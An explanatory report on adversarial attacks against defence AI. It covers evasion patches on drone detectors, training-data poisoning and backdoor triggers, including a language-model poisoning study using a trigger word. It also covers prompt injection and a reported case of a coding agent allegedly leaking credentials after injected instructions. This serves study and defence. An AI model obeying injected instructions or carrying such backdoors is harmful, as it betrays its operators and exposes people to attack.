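# Adversarial vulnerabilities of defence AI systems, and the trade-off between secrecy and external scrutiny

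## What are defence AI systems, and what counts as an attack on one?

A defence AI system is a military system that uses a machine-learning model for perception, decision-making, steering or advice. The system includes the sensors, data and people around the model. Examples are software that outlines possible targets in drone video, a drone that steers itself over the last stretch of its flight, and a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports for a staff officer. An adversarial attack is a deliberate act by an opponent that makes the model produce a wrong or harmful output, or reveal information.

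The study of such attacks began in civilian computing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Most of the vocabulary below comes from this taxonomy.

### Models and their parameters

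A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers collect examples, each an input x paired with the right answer y, and a training program adjusts the parameters θ until the function's output f(x; θ) is as close to y as it can get, on average, over all the examples. The parameters usually stay fixed after that, and the model applies them to unlabelled inputs. How a model responds to an image of a tank therefore depends on the pictures of tanks in its training set, and an inspector who opens the model's file will find no line of code that contains the rule for "tank".

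An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as truck, tank or bus. An object detector, which suits drone video, also returns a box around each thing it labels. A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Vassilev and colleagues call the first two kinds of model predictive AI and the third generative AI.

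Classifiers and language models differ in two ways that matter for security. A classifier can only choose a wrong label from its list, whereas a language model can produce any text, including commands to other software if engineers have connected it to some. A language model also receives its operator's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two.

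### One drone image, from sensor to operator

Project Maven is an example of a defence AI system. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) started it in 2017 to label drone imagery, and the software company Palantir has since developed it into Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that identifies targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Suppose a drone passes over a parked truck.

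The camera turns light from the truck into numbers. Because the truck belongs to the opponent, they can change those numbers without a computer, using a net, a painted pattern or a decoy. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, singles out this route, in which the attacker alters the environment without touching the surfaces that cybersecurity normally protects.

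The video travels by radio to a ground station and then to a data store, where people draw boxes round the vehicles and label them. An intruder in the store can change images or labels. If footage from operations is later used for training, an opponent who cannot get into the store can still influence the data by staging scenes for the camera. To train the system, engineers often adapt a model that someone else has trained, using public image collections and open-source code. A hostile contributor may have tampered with one of those components long before the programme downloaded it.

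The finished parameter file goes to a server or to a computer aboard the drone, where the model takes in new frames and outputs labelled boxes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven's screen outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. The platform merges more than 150 data sources, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. An opponent who captures a drone with the model aboard may be able to copy the file, or to show the model images until the battery runs out.

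The operator is at the end of the chain and accepts or rejects the box. Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. An opponent can also deceive the operator, for instance by planting a false report that seems to confirm a false box. Operators' corrections can become labels for the next round of training. The National Academies committee saw a trade-off here that no design removes, because retraining on operational data keeps a model up to date but also lets in whatever the enemy chose to put in front of the sensors.

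### The main types of attack

Most attacks go after the input x, the parameters θ, or the examples from which training produced them.

An *evasion attack* changes the input to a trained model so that the model makes an error. In the classic laboratory version, the altered input stays close to the original by some measure of distance, often so close that a person would not notice the change, but the model labels it differently. A military example would be a pattern on a truck's roof that makes a detector label the truck a bus or fail to detect it.

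*Poisoning* is tampering with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, describes a sonar classifier that loses its ability to tell friendly ships from hostile ones. Her examples are hypothetical, as are the others here. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might detect armoured vehicles reliably in every acceptance test but miss any that have a particular mark on the turret. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data must control some of the training examples and, later, the scene where the trigger has to appear. An enemy already has the second kind of control if the trigger is a mark it can paint on its own vehicles.

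In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions for a language model in text or images, and the model follows them instead of treating them as part of the material. The attacker may type the instructions in directly or, more plausibly in war, leave them in a document that the model will later process. For example, a file on a captured phone could contain an instruction for any AI summariser to omit all mention of a certain bridge.

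Other attacks are meant to obtain information. *Model extraction* means copying a model by querying it. For example, someone who has captured a drone could show it thousands of images, record the labels it gives them, and train a copy on the pairs. *Model inversion* means recovering facts about the training data from the model's outputs, such as which enemy vehicles the drone's makers had photographed, though sources use different terms. Vassilev and colleagues write of data reconstruction and related privacy attacks, while the National Academies also use "inversion" for reverse engineering the model's inner workings.

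A *transfer attack* is built on one model and used against another that the attacker cannot inspect. It can work because models trained for similar jobs tend to share weaknesses. An army could design a camouflage pattern against an open-weight detector (one whose parameters anyone can download) and paint it on its trucks without having seen the enemy's software.

Besides attacks that cause wrong answers or leaks, Vassilev and colleagues include attacks on availability. One example is the energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that require an unusual amount of computation. On a small drone, this could delay an answer or drain the battery.

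### How much the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks and tests by level of access to the system. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the model's design and parameters. A programme's own engineers have it, as would a spy who stole all of this information. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, as when someone captures a drone but cannot open its files.

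Vassilev and colleagues use only these three categories, and their black-box category includes attackers with no knowledge at all. For military systems, it helps to have a separate term, hidden-box, for attackers at the bottom of that range, who cannot even submit an input and read the result. The crew of the truck under the drone is usually in that position. They can see whether a missile comes, but not which label the model gave their truck or how high that label scored.

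The attacker's level of access matters because much published research assumes extensive access. The National Academies committee found that attacks needing unimpeded access to the model were unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with ordinary protections. It heavily qualified this finding because an attack developed on a more accessible model may still work on the fielded one, and manipulating the scene requires no access at all.

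### Errors, jamming and hacking

An ordinary error is not caused by an opponent. In the committee's example, a detector trained without any winter images will do badly in freezing weather. War on the Rocks, an American defence-policy site, reported in 2026 that Maven had identified objects less accurately than human analysts in Army evaluations in 2024. On the screen, a missed truck looks the same whether fog or a painted pattern caused the miss. That may be why the National Academies defined "AI corruption" to include both deliberate and unintentional causes. Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy. Their narrower usage suits the question of what an enemy can do, but anyone investigating a failure has to start with the broader one. Ordinary camouflage is a borderline case. It hides the truck from people as well as from models, but if an opponent uses it to make a model err, it meets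 the definition of an evasion attack.

Jamming floods a radio receiver with noise so that a video link or satellite-navigation signal fails. The model then gets no input or corrupted input, but its parameters do not cause the failure. Spoofing, which feeds a receiver a false signal, is closer to evasion when a model interprets that signal.

Conventional hacking uses stolen passwords or faulty software, and it works just as well on systems without AI. Vassilev and colleagues leave it to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, but it may be the larger danger in practice. The National Academies committee judged that the most likely risks to an AI component come through cyber access to it, and that traditional threats often dominate the new ones. A break-in is also an obvious way to reach the training data.

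The two kinds of attack begin to merge when the target is an AI agent, a language model that can run software by itself. WIRED reported in October 2026 that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal coding agent to a Pentagon network for about two months, and that the agent appeared to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, that website had a known flaw that let attackers inject instructions into such an agent and steal credentials. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in this case, and Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

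### What is in use in late 2026

Maven is the most widely documented system. A Pentagon official told a conference that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official there said that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. These figures are the Pentagon's own, and they don't show how many of the targets were correct. *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, published by The Vanguard USA, reports that the Marine Corps opened accounts to units at every level from 1 October, on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks.

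Allies are also buying the system. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reported that NATO declared its version fully ready in June, though Germany and France have not adopted the system for their own forces. Poland has signed a $300 million contract, according to *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Public sources on autonomous vehicles say more about budgets than about performance. The US defence budget for fiscal year 2026 was the first with a separate line for AI and autonomy, at $13.4 billion. Tom's Hardware lists $9.4 billion of that for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for maritime systems and $1.2 billion for supporting software, leaving about $1.1 billion for everything else, including ground vehicles. In these vehicles, a model's output may control the steering directly, without an analyst checking it first.

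Commercial language models now run on both classified and unclassified military networks. War on the Rocks reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Epic Fury. The Pentagon was already in dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and it has since brought in other suppliers. A senior official told reporters that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven's users were working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

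GenAI.mil, a separate portal for unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*), but that still leaves a good deal of advising and summarising. US officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (UA.News, *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*), and any page written by an opponent could carry a prompt injection.

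### Secrecy rules, and the trade-off

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing a piece of information would damage national security. The United States uses three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, based on how severe the damage would be. The Pentagon keeps classified material on SIPRNet and, for top secret material, JWICS, both of which are isolated from outside networks.

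A clearance is a government decision, made after a background check, that a person may see information up to a given classification level. The holder must also need the particular information for their job. In the United States, getting a clearance takes most of a year, according to War on the Rocks.

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material with restrictions on access, handling and disclosure. Much of it is harmless on its own, but a former National Security Agency hacker quoted by IBTimes UK warned that such details, when combined, can reveal something that would be classified.

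These rules cover most of what a tester of a defence AI system would ask for, such as the training images, the parameter file and the list of known failures. An attacker would want the same things. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries, so a thorough tester needs the same access as a successful spy. The National Academies committee warned that an enemy who sees the training and test data, even without changing it, gains an important tool for working out how to make the system fail in the field. Suppose a test report records that a detector misses trucks under netting when the sun is low. Engineers can use the report to gather more images of netted trucks and retrain the model, but until they finish, an opponent with a copy can use it to hide a convoy.

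## How can an enemy make a military vision system misread what it sees?

An evasion attack on a drone's detector usually aims for a false negative, where the detector misses a real object. The detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and draws a box around it only if the score passes a threshold. If an attacker pushes a truck's score below that threshold, no box appears around the truck on the operator's screen. An attacker can also aim for a false positive, where the detector draws a box around something worthless. The mathematics is the same for both.

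### A small change to every pixel

A linear classifier for tanks multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and returns "tank" if the total is above zero:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most e. Where the weight is positive, darkening the pixel by e lowers the score by e times the weight. Where the weight is negative, brightening the pixel has the same effect. An attacker who picks the worst direction at every pixel shifts the score by

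Δs = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the sum in brackets is 100. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and e is 0.02, each pixel changes by at most a fiftieth of its range, which a person would hardly notice. The score still shifts by 0.02 × 100 = 2.0, so a picture that scored 1.5, and counted as a tank, now scores −0.5.

Random speckle of the same strength would barely change the score, because about half the changes would raise it and half would lower it. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random speckle typically shifts the score by 0.02, a hundredth of the deliberate shift. A detector can therefore cope with dirt and sensor noise but still fail on a pattern computed to fool it.

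A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because its many layers combine the pixel values in nonlinear ways. But for any particular image, software can compute the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. For small changes to that image, an attacker can use the gradient in place of fixed weights. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the network's parameters, whereas the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, changes every pixel once, by an amount e, in whichever direction worsens the score. Because the gradient is only accurate close to the image for which it was computed, stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it after each one.

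How well such an attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as ships and trucks. The network labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. When the attacker lacked the model, they trained a stand-in and used a transfer attack.

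| What the attacker had | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| The exact parameters | 8% |
| Training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10 per cent, so even the least informed attacker left the classifier close to useless. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 made that attacker's task easier, because its pictures are so alike that a stand-in model closely resembles the target. An army that trained a stand-in for an enemy's detector on its own photographs would probably do worse.

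### From pixels to paint

All of those attacks edited image files. The crew of a truck can't edit the drone's video, but they control a small part of the scene. Brown and colleagues showed in 2017 that altering a small part can be enough if the change is large. A sticker with the right pattern can dominate a classifier's output whatever else is in the picture. The drawback is that anyone who looks at the truck will see the sticker.

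The pattern must then be printed and photographed through the air before it reaches the model. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured how much this hinders the attacker. In its example, a decal two metres wide contains a grid of 256 by 256 coloured cells, and each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground. The whole decal is therefore about 36 pixels wide in the image. About seven cells fall across each pixel, and the sensor averages them, which removes the fine detail.

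In their simulations, a decal viewed from almost directly overhead succeeded 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent at 30 to 40 metres, and under 4 per cent above 50 metres. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29 per cent within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond sixty degrees. Time of day made less difference, with success rates between 11 and 17 per cent. These figures are for a model to which the attacker had full access.

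A printer can't reproduce every colour that a screen can, but limiting an attack to printable colours doesn't always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could produce and restricted the decal to those. The attack became more successful on three of six models that label images pixel by pixel. It became less successful on some other models, and the researchers could not explain why.

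A pattern optimised for one photograph tends to work only for that photograph. The remedy, which Athalye and colleagues formalised under the name expectation over transformation, is to optimise for the average of many simulated views:

choose p to minimise the average, over t, of s(t(x, p))

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph, s is the detector's score for the vehicle, and t is a random combination of distance, rotation, brightness and blur. The program pastes the current patch into a batch of photographs, varies each one at random, runs the detector, and computes how the average score would change with each pixel of the patch. It then adjusts the patch slightly and repeats the process. Features that lower the score from most angles build up, while those that lower it from one angle and raise it from another cancel out.

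Averaging can't bring back detail that the camera never records, and simulating more conditions may weaken the patch. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added artificial snow, rain and fog to the simulated views. Their roof patch then cut the detector's score by 54 per cent instead of 73, and was also less effective on test images with weather in them.

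The best-known early demonstrations took place at ground level. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle whose pattern made a classifier label it a rifle. Eykholt and colleagues (2017) put printed alterations on road signs and photographed them from various distances and angles. A classifier misclassified an altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a result the National Academies committee cites as the famous case of its kind.

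### Aircraft, cars and scale models

Researchers at TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation, applied the idea to aerial surveillance, together with the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) started from the problem that nets conceal a vehicle well enough, but an aircraft is too large to cover quickly and its outline may still show. They also noted that if software screens the footage and passes only its detections to an analyst, the analyst never sees an aircraft that the software misses, even if the patch on its wing would be obvious to a person.

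They trained patches against YOLOv2, a widely used detector, on satellite and aerial pictures of aircraft. Aircraft can point in any direction, so the program rotated the patch at random, and the finished patterns were mostly circular. They measured the detector's performance by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it raises false alarms. As a control, they also pasted on patches of random colours.

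A patch one tenth the width and length of the box around the aircraft cut average precision to 37.8, compared with 94.0 for a random patch of the same size. Doubling the patch's width and length lowered the figures to 5.6 and 52.3. A patch beside the aircraft had much less effect (83.3 against 99.0), as did one in duller colours. Adhikari and colleagues added every patch digitally. They expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but had not tested one on a real aircraft.

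Woo and Lee tested printed patches on real cars against YOLOv3, a detector to which the attacker had full access. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. One set of 5,225 frames came from the height of a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and another of 2,126 frames came from a drone at about 60 metres. From the building, the roof patch cut the detector's score for a car to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal, and it worked on moving cars too. Results from the drone were more erratic. The score fell to 21 per cent of normal for one parked car in shade, but only to 75 per cent for another in sunlight.

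Strips laid on the ground around the car worked best in computer tests, but in the street they left 43 to 75 per cent of the score intact. Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to an earlier publication, so the footage may be older than the paper.

*ARMOR* (2026), which presents a method for training detectors to withstand patches, reports another test on a real car. A printed roof patch cut an ordinary detector's confidence to 0.01, almost as low as the digital version did. Motion blur weakened the patch only slightly, raising confidence to 0.11. A detector hardened with the paper's method kept a confidence of 0.75, or 0.59 with blur. The attacker had the training data and the original model, so the result doesn't show how the hardened detector would perform against a patch optimised on it. The test also reuses a side-street setting from earlier work and may not be independent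 of Woo and Lee's.

Camouflage that covers the whole vehicle depends less on the viewing angle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a full camouflage pattern on a 1:18 scale model succeeded in 66 to 73 per cent of trials against three families of detector, at various angles and distances. The success rate was lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

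Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast vehicles with and without a printed decal, at distances scaled to match their intended range of heights, roughly 20 to 50 metres. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. This sample is too small to rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate that the simulation had predicted. Even if the true rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would happen one time in twenty.

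Some of the apparent contradiction between these results arises because the tests measure different things. If a car's detection score falls by two thirds, the operator's threshold determines whether the car still appears on the screen. The tests also vary in how well they separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of having any sticker on the vehicle. In Woo and Lee's digital trials, a roof patch of random colours cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 20, and the optimised patch cut it to 6. Shrestha and colleagues found that between half and nine tenths of their apparent success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. Published success rates that don't control for this effect are probably too high.

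All of these detectors were research models. A fielded military detector has its own camera and training data, so it could be easier or harder to evade. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its SABER programme partly to find out.

### RAND's case against the threat

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies. They considered only attacks that change the physical scene or the transmitted signal, because an enemy who can edit pixels inside a military network can do worse things than add subtle noise.

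For the field test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property of desert and dense foliage, with and without printed patches, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of three detectors. Digital versions of the patches had cut detection almost to zero, but the printed ones only confused the detectors at around 100 feet (30 metres), where the software took the Jeep for two objects. Above that height the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team then extrapolated to the distances at which large surveillance aircraft operate and estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, so only a more or less stationary target could use one.

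They also argued that a patch on a moving vehicle could work in 99 per cent of video frames and still fail to hide it. At 30 frames a second, the detector would find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough for tracking software to follow it.

The 100-foot limit has not held up as a general rule. Woo and Lee's figures come from about 130 and 200 feet, and they include moving cars. The number of pixels the pattern fills is what matters, and that depends on the lens, the sensor and the size of the patch as much as on height. RAND's Jeep test was also limited because two of the three detectors were not built for desert scenes and one often labelled the Jeep a building.

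The video argument assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, as Zhang and colleagues say in a note. But two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. A truck could then go unseen for one long stretch and be plainly visible for another. This makes little difference to a surveillance aircraft that circles for hours, but a small attack drone may have only seconds to pick a target, and the truck could stay hidden for all of them.

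RAND's claim that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective rests on limited measurement. The study made its direct comparison in audio, using software that identifies speakers from intercepted speech, and did not test camouflage nets against adversarial patches. The software was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings and 70 per cent after an adversarial attack. Adding static reduced its accuracy to 56 per cent, and lowering the sampling rate, a change listeners could not hear, reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, which was designed to attack transcription software. The claim is still plausible for trucks, because they can be hidden under trees.

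Adhikari and colleagues argue that nets are impractical for aircraft. Wise and Plested (2022) agree in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, and claim to have patches that conceal large assets from detectors without being obvious to people. A parked aircraft is also the kind of stationary, valuable target for which RAND conceded that a patch might be feasible.

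*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) supports RAND on another point, finding that academic attacks may fail in real situations and that a cyber attack on the AI is often more practical if the attacker can get in. The National Academies committee had already reached a similar view. RAND's conclusion looks sound for high-altitude surveillance that draws on several sensors. It is much less certain for cheap, low-flying drones with one camera, which RAND's field test barely covered. It does not cover decoys, which the study left for future work.

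### What a second sensor adds

A printed pattern that confuses a camera has no particular effect on a radar, which measures reflected radio waves. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals. The benefit depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss a truck 90 per cent of the time, and the radar independently misses it 20 per cent of the time. If the system raises an alert when either sensor finds the truck, it misses the truck 18 per cent of the time. If it requires both to find the truck, it misses 92 per cent of the time. The first rule makes hiding harder but is more vulnerable to decoys, because an enemy has to deceive only one sensor to cause a false alarm.

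Radar is also vulnerable. The published attacks on radar classifiers that Zhang and colleagues cite had all been digital. They simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots on radar images, and added one to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back to 56. A bright spot might also draw an analyst's attention and lead them to send an aircraft with a camera.

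The weak assumption in the arithmetic is that sensors fail independently. Zhang and colleagues show why with a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Two of the three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed as well. The software also discarded its record of her movement every time it changed its label for her, which happened at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. A better design keeps a running model of each detected object and adds every new sighting to it, whatever the label.

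A similar idea works with a single camera. Because a patch works best at one apparent size, an operator can enlarge and shrink each frame, run detectors on all the versions, and ask a person to look if the results disagree.

### Striped trucks, tyres and decoys

Photographs that appeared in June 2026 show Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones, including the US-made Hornet, which reportedly costs about $6,000. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, an operator chooses a target, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack by itself.

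The stripes rely on being unfamiliar to the detector. There is no sign that their painters used a detector to compute the pattern, as researchers do for adversarial patches in the laboratory. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect its performance. He added that armies have a reason to keep such detectors narrow, so that a model trained on military buses does not label school buses as military. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin also thought the paint might work better than many people assume.

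These are predictions based on how classifiers work. The photographs show that Russian crews painted trucks, and the choice of pattern suggests that they meant to fool machines. To show that the paint works, someone would have to run the same detector on striped and plain trucks in the same light, or compare losses between striped and plain convoys that were otherwise similar.

The history of the design suggests that the second method's effect may be hard to measure. Britain's navy painted ships in "dazzle" patterns in the First World War to make submarine commanders misjudge their course, but even with full records it could not tell whether the paint had saved ships. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) gives the Admiralty's figures from 1918. Submarines attacked dazzle ships on 1.47 per cent of sailings and unpainted ships on 1.12 per cent. Among ships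 hit by torpedoes, 43 per cent of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54 per cent of the others.

Russia's earlier measure, laying car tyres on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023, is also hard to assess. The tyres would change an aircraft's appearance from above at almost no cost, which fits RAND's point about cheap methods, but a photograph doesn't show what score a detector gave the aircraft. Decoys are even harder to interpret, because a dummy launcher that looks real to a pilot will probably look real to a detector too, so a missile fired at one is not evidence that an AI made the mistake. Decoys could still be the more serious problem for an automated system. Zhang and colleagues note that many false detections would take up the time of the analysts who have to check them, until the army stops relying on the software, although each exposed decoy also provides a new training example.

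The stripes make a truck stand out to any human pilot watching the video, and Fast Company points out that they do nothing against thermal cameras. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* cites analysts who say many drones carry thermal sensors and developers can retrain the models quickly. Humphreys also expects a cycle in which engineers retrain the models on thousands of images of painted trucks and the painters then change the pattern.

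The conspicuous paint may be easier to counter than a good laboratory patch, because anyone can notice a zebra-striped truck. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and that a software update can reach the field in hours, but the time needed to notice an attack depends on luck and spot checks, because the detector gives no alert when it misses an object. By the time RFE/RL published its report, a Russian truck had appeared in a different, swirling pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that Ukraine was adapting too but would not give specifics.

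## How can training data, model files and text inputs be corrupted?

Engineers who retrain a detector on pictures of an enemy's striped trucks are using scenes that the enemy arranged. The enemy gains nothing in this case, because the labels are right and the detector needs to learn the stripes. But an opponent who knows that its vehicles will end up in a training set can choose what to show in order to poison the model. Unlike an evasion attack, which exploits weaknesses a model already has, poisoning creates new ones that are present in every copy of the model.

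### How a model learns a trigger

The linear tank classifier described earlier can show how a backdoor forms. Add one more input, m, which equals 1 if the turret has a certain mark and 0 if it doesn't:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b + vm

Clean training pictures don't contain the mark, so m is always 0, the weight v never affects the score, and training doesn't change it. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of marked tanks with the label "no tank". Apart from the mark, these look like ordinary tanks, so the training program can fit them without getting ordinary tanks wrong only by making v strongly negative. If an ordinary tank scores 1.5 and v ends up at −4, a marked tank (m = 1) scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and the classifier misses it. In a real photograph the mark is a pattern of pixels, and a deep network has to learn to compute m from them, but the effect is similar.

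Acceptance tests use ordinary photographs. If none of them contains the mark, the classifier always multiplies −4 by zero, and the poisoned model scores as well as a clean one, however many photographs the testers use.

Research on backdoors in image classifiers began with the BadNets attack. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that researchers have since used T-shirts, Post-it notes and flower stickers as triggers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a face-recognition model from 2017 that accepted anyone wearing one particular pair of reading glasses as an authorised user. The glasses worked from different angles, but another pair did not work.

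### Battlefield data as a way in

Ukraine has the largest known collection of images from a current war, and it is sharing them with allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported in March that allies could train drone software on a constantly updated set that includes millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. In August Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which collects data from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Resilience Media reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the datasets he opened in March are already used to train target detection in DELTA, the country's battle-management system. Fresh data matters because equipment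 at the front changes within months or sometimes weeks, according to an estimate by CEPA, a Washington think tank.

None of these sources reports any poisoning. Russian forces control what many of the cameras record, but Ukraine and its partners label the images. An attacker without access to the labels would need scenes that people label correctly but that still teach the model something false, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also changes the labels.

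Suppose an army paints a yellow diamond on the roofs of civilian buses near the front, and on nothing else, for two months. Its opponent's annotators correctly label pictures of the buses as civilian. A detector retrained on those pictures may learn to treat the diamond as evidence of a civilian vehicle. The army then paints the diamond on its ammunition trucks. It can't see whether the pictures entered the training set or whether the detector learned to rely on the diamond, and would find out only by watching what happened to the trucks. But once the opponent and its allies train on the same pictures, one staged scene could affect all their models.

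### How many poisoned examples it takes

The most relevant public test on military vehicles comes from TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the aircraft patches. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues gathered 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small coloured patch into some of the training pictures, changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck", and trained detectors on the resulting dataset.

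With a fifth of the training pictures poisoned, the patch produced the wrong label at most 10 per cent of the time. With two fifths poisoned, that rose to 52.2 per cent at best, but the detector's score on clean pictures fell from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100, which its owners would probably notice. The poisoned detectors also mislabelled many clean pictures as trucks, often at a similar rate to pictures with the patch. Much of the apparent success may therefore have come from the many wrong labels in the training data rather than from the patch.

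This is somewhat reassuring about crude poisoning, but a fifth of 1,456 pictures is fewer than 300. If an attacker always needs to poison a fifth of the data, a set of millions of images is practically safe, but not if a few hundred pictures are enough whatever the size of the set. The TNO experiment can't show which is true because it used only one small set.

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a direct test of data poisoning in language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by a trigger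 (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers had the models continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 already means the text is visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200.

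The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Dividing by the size of each training set gives their share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

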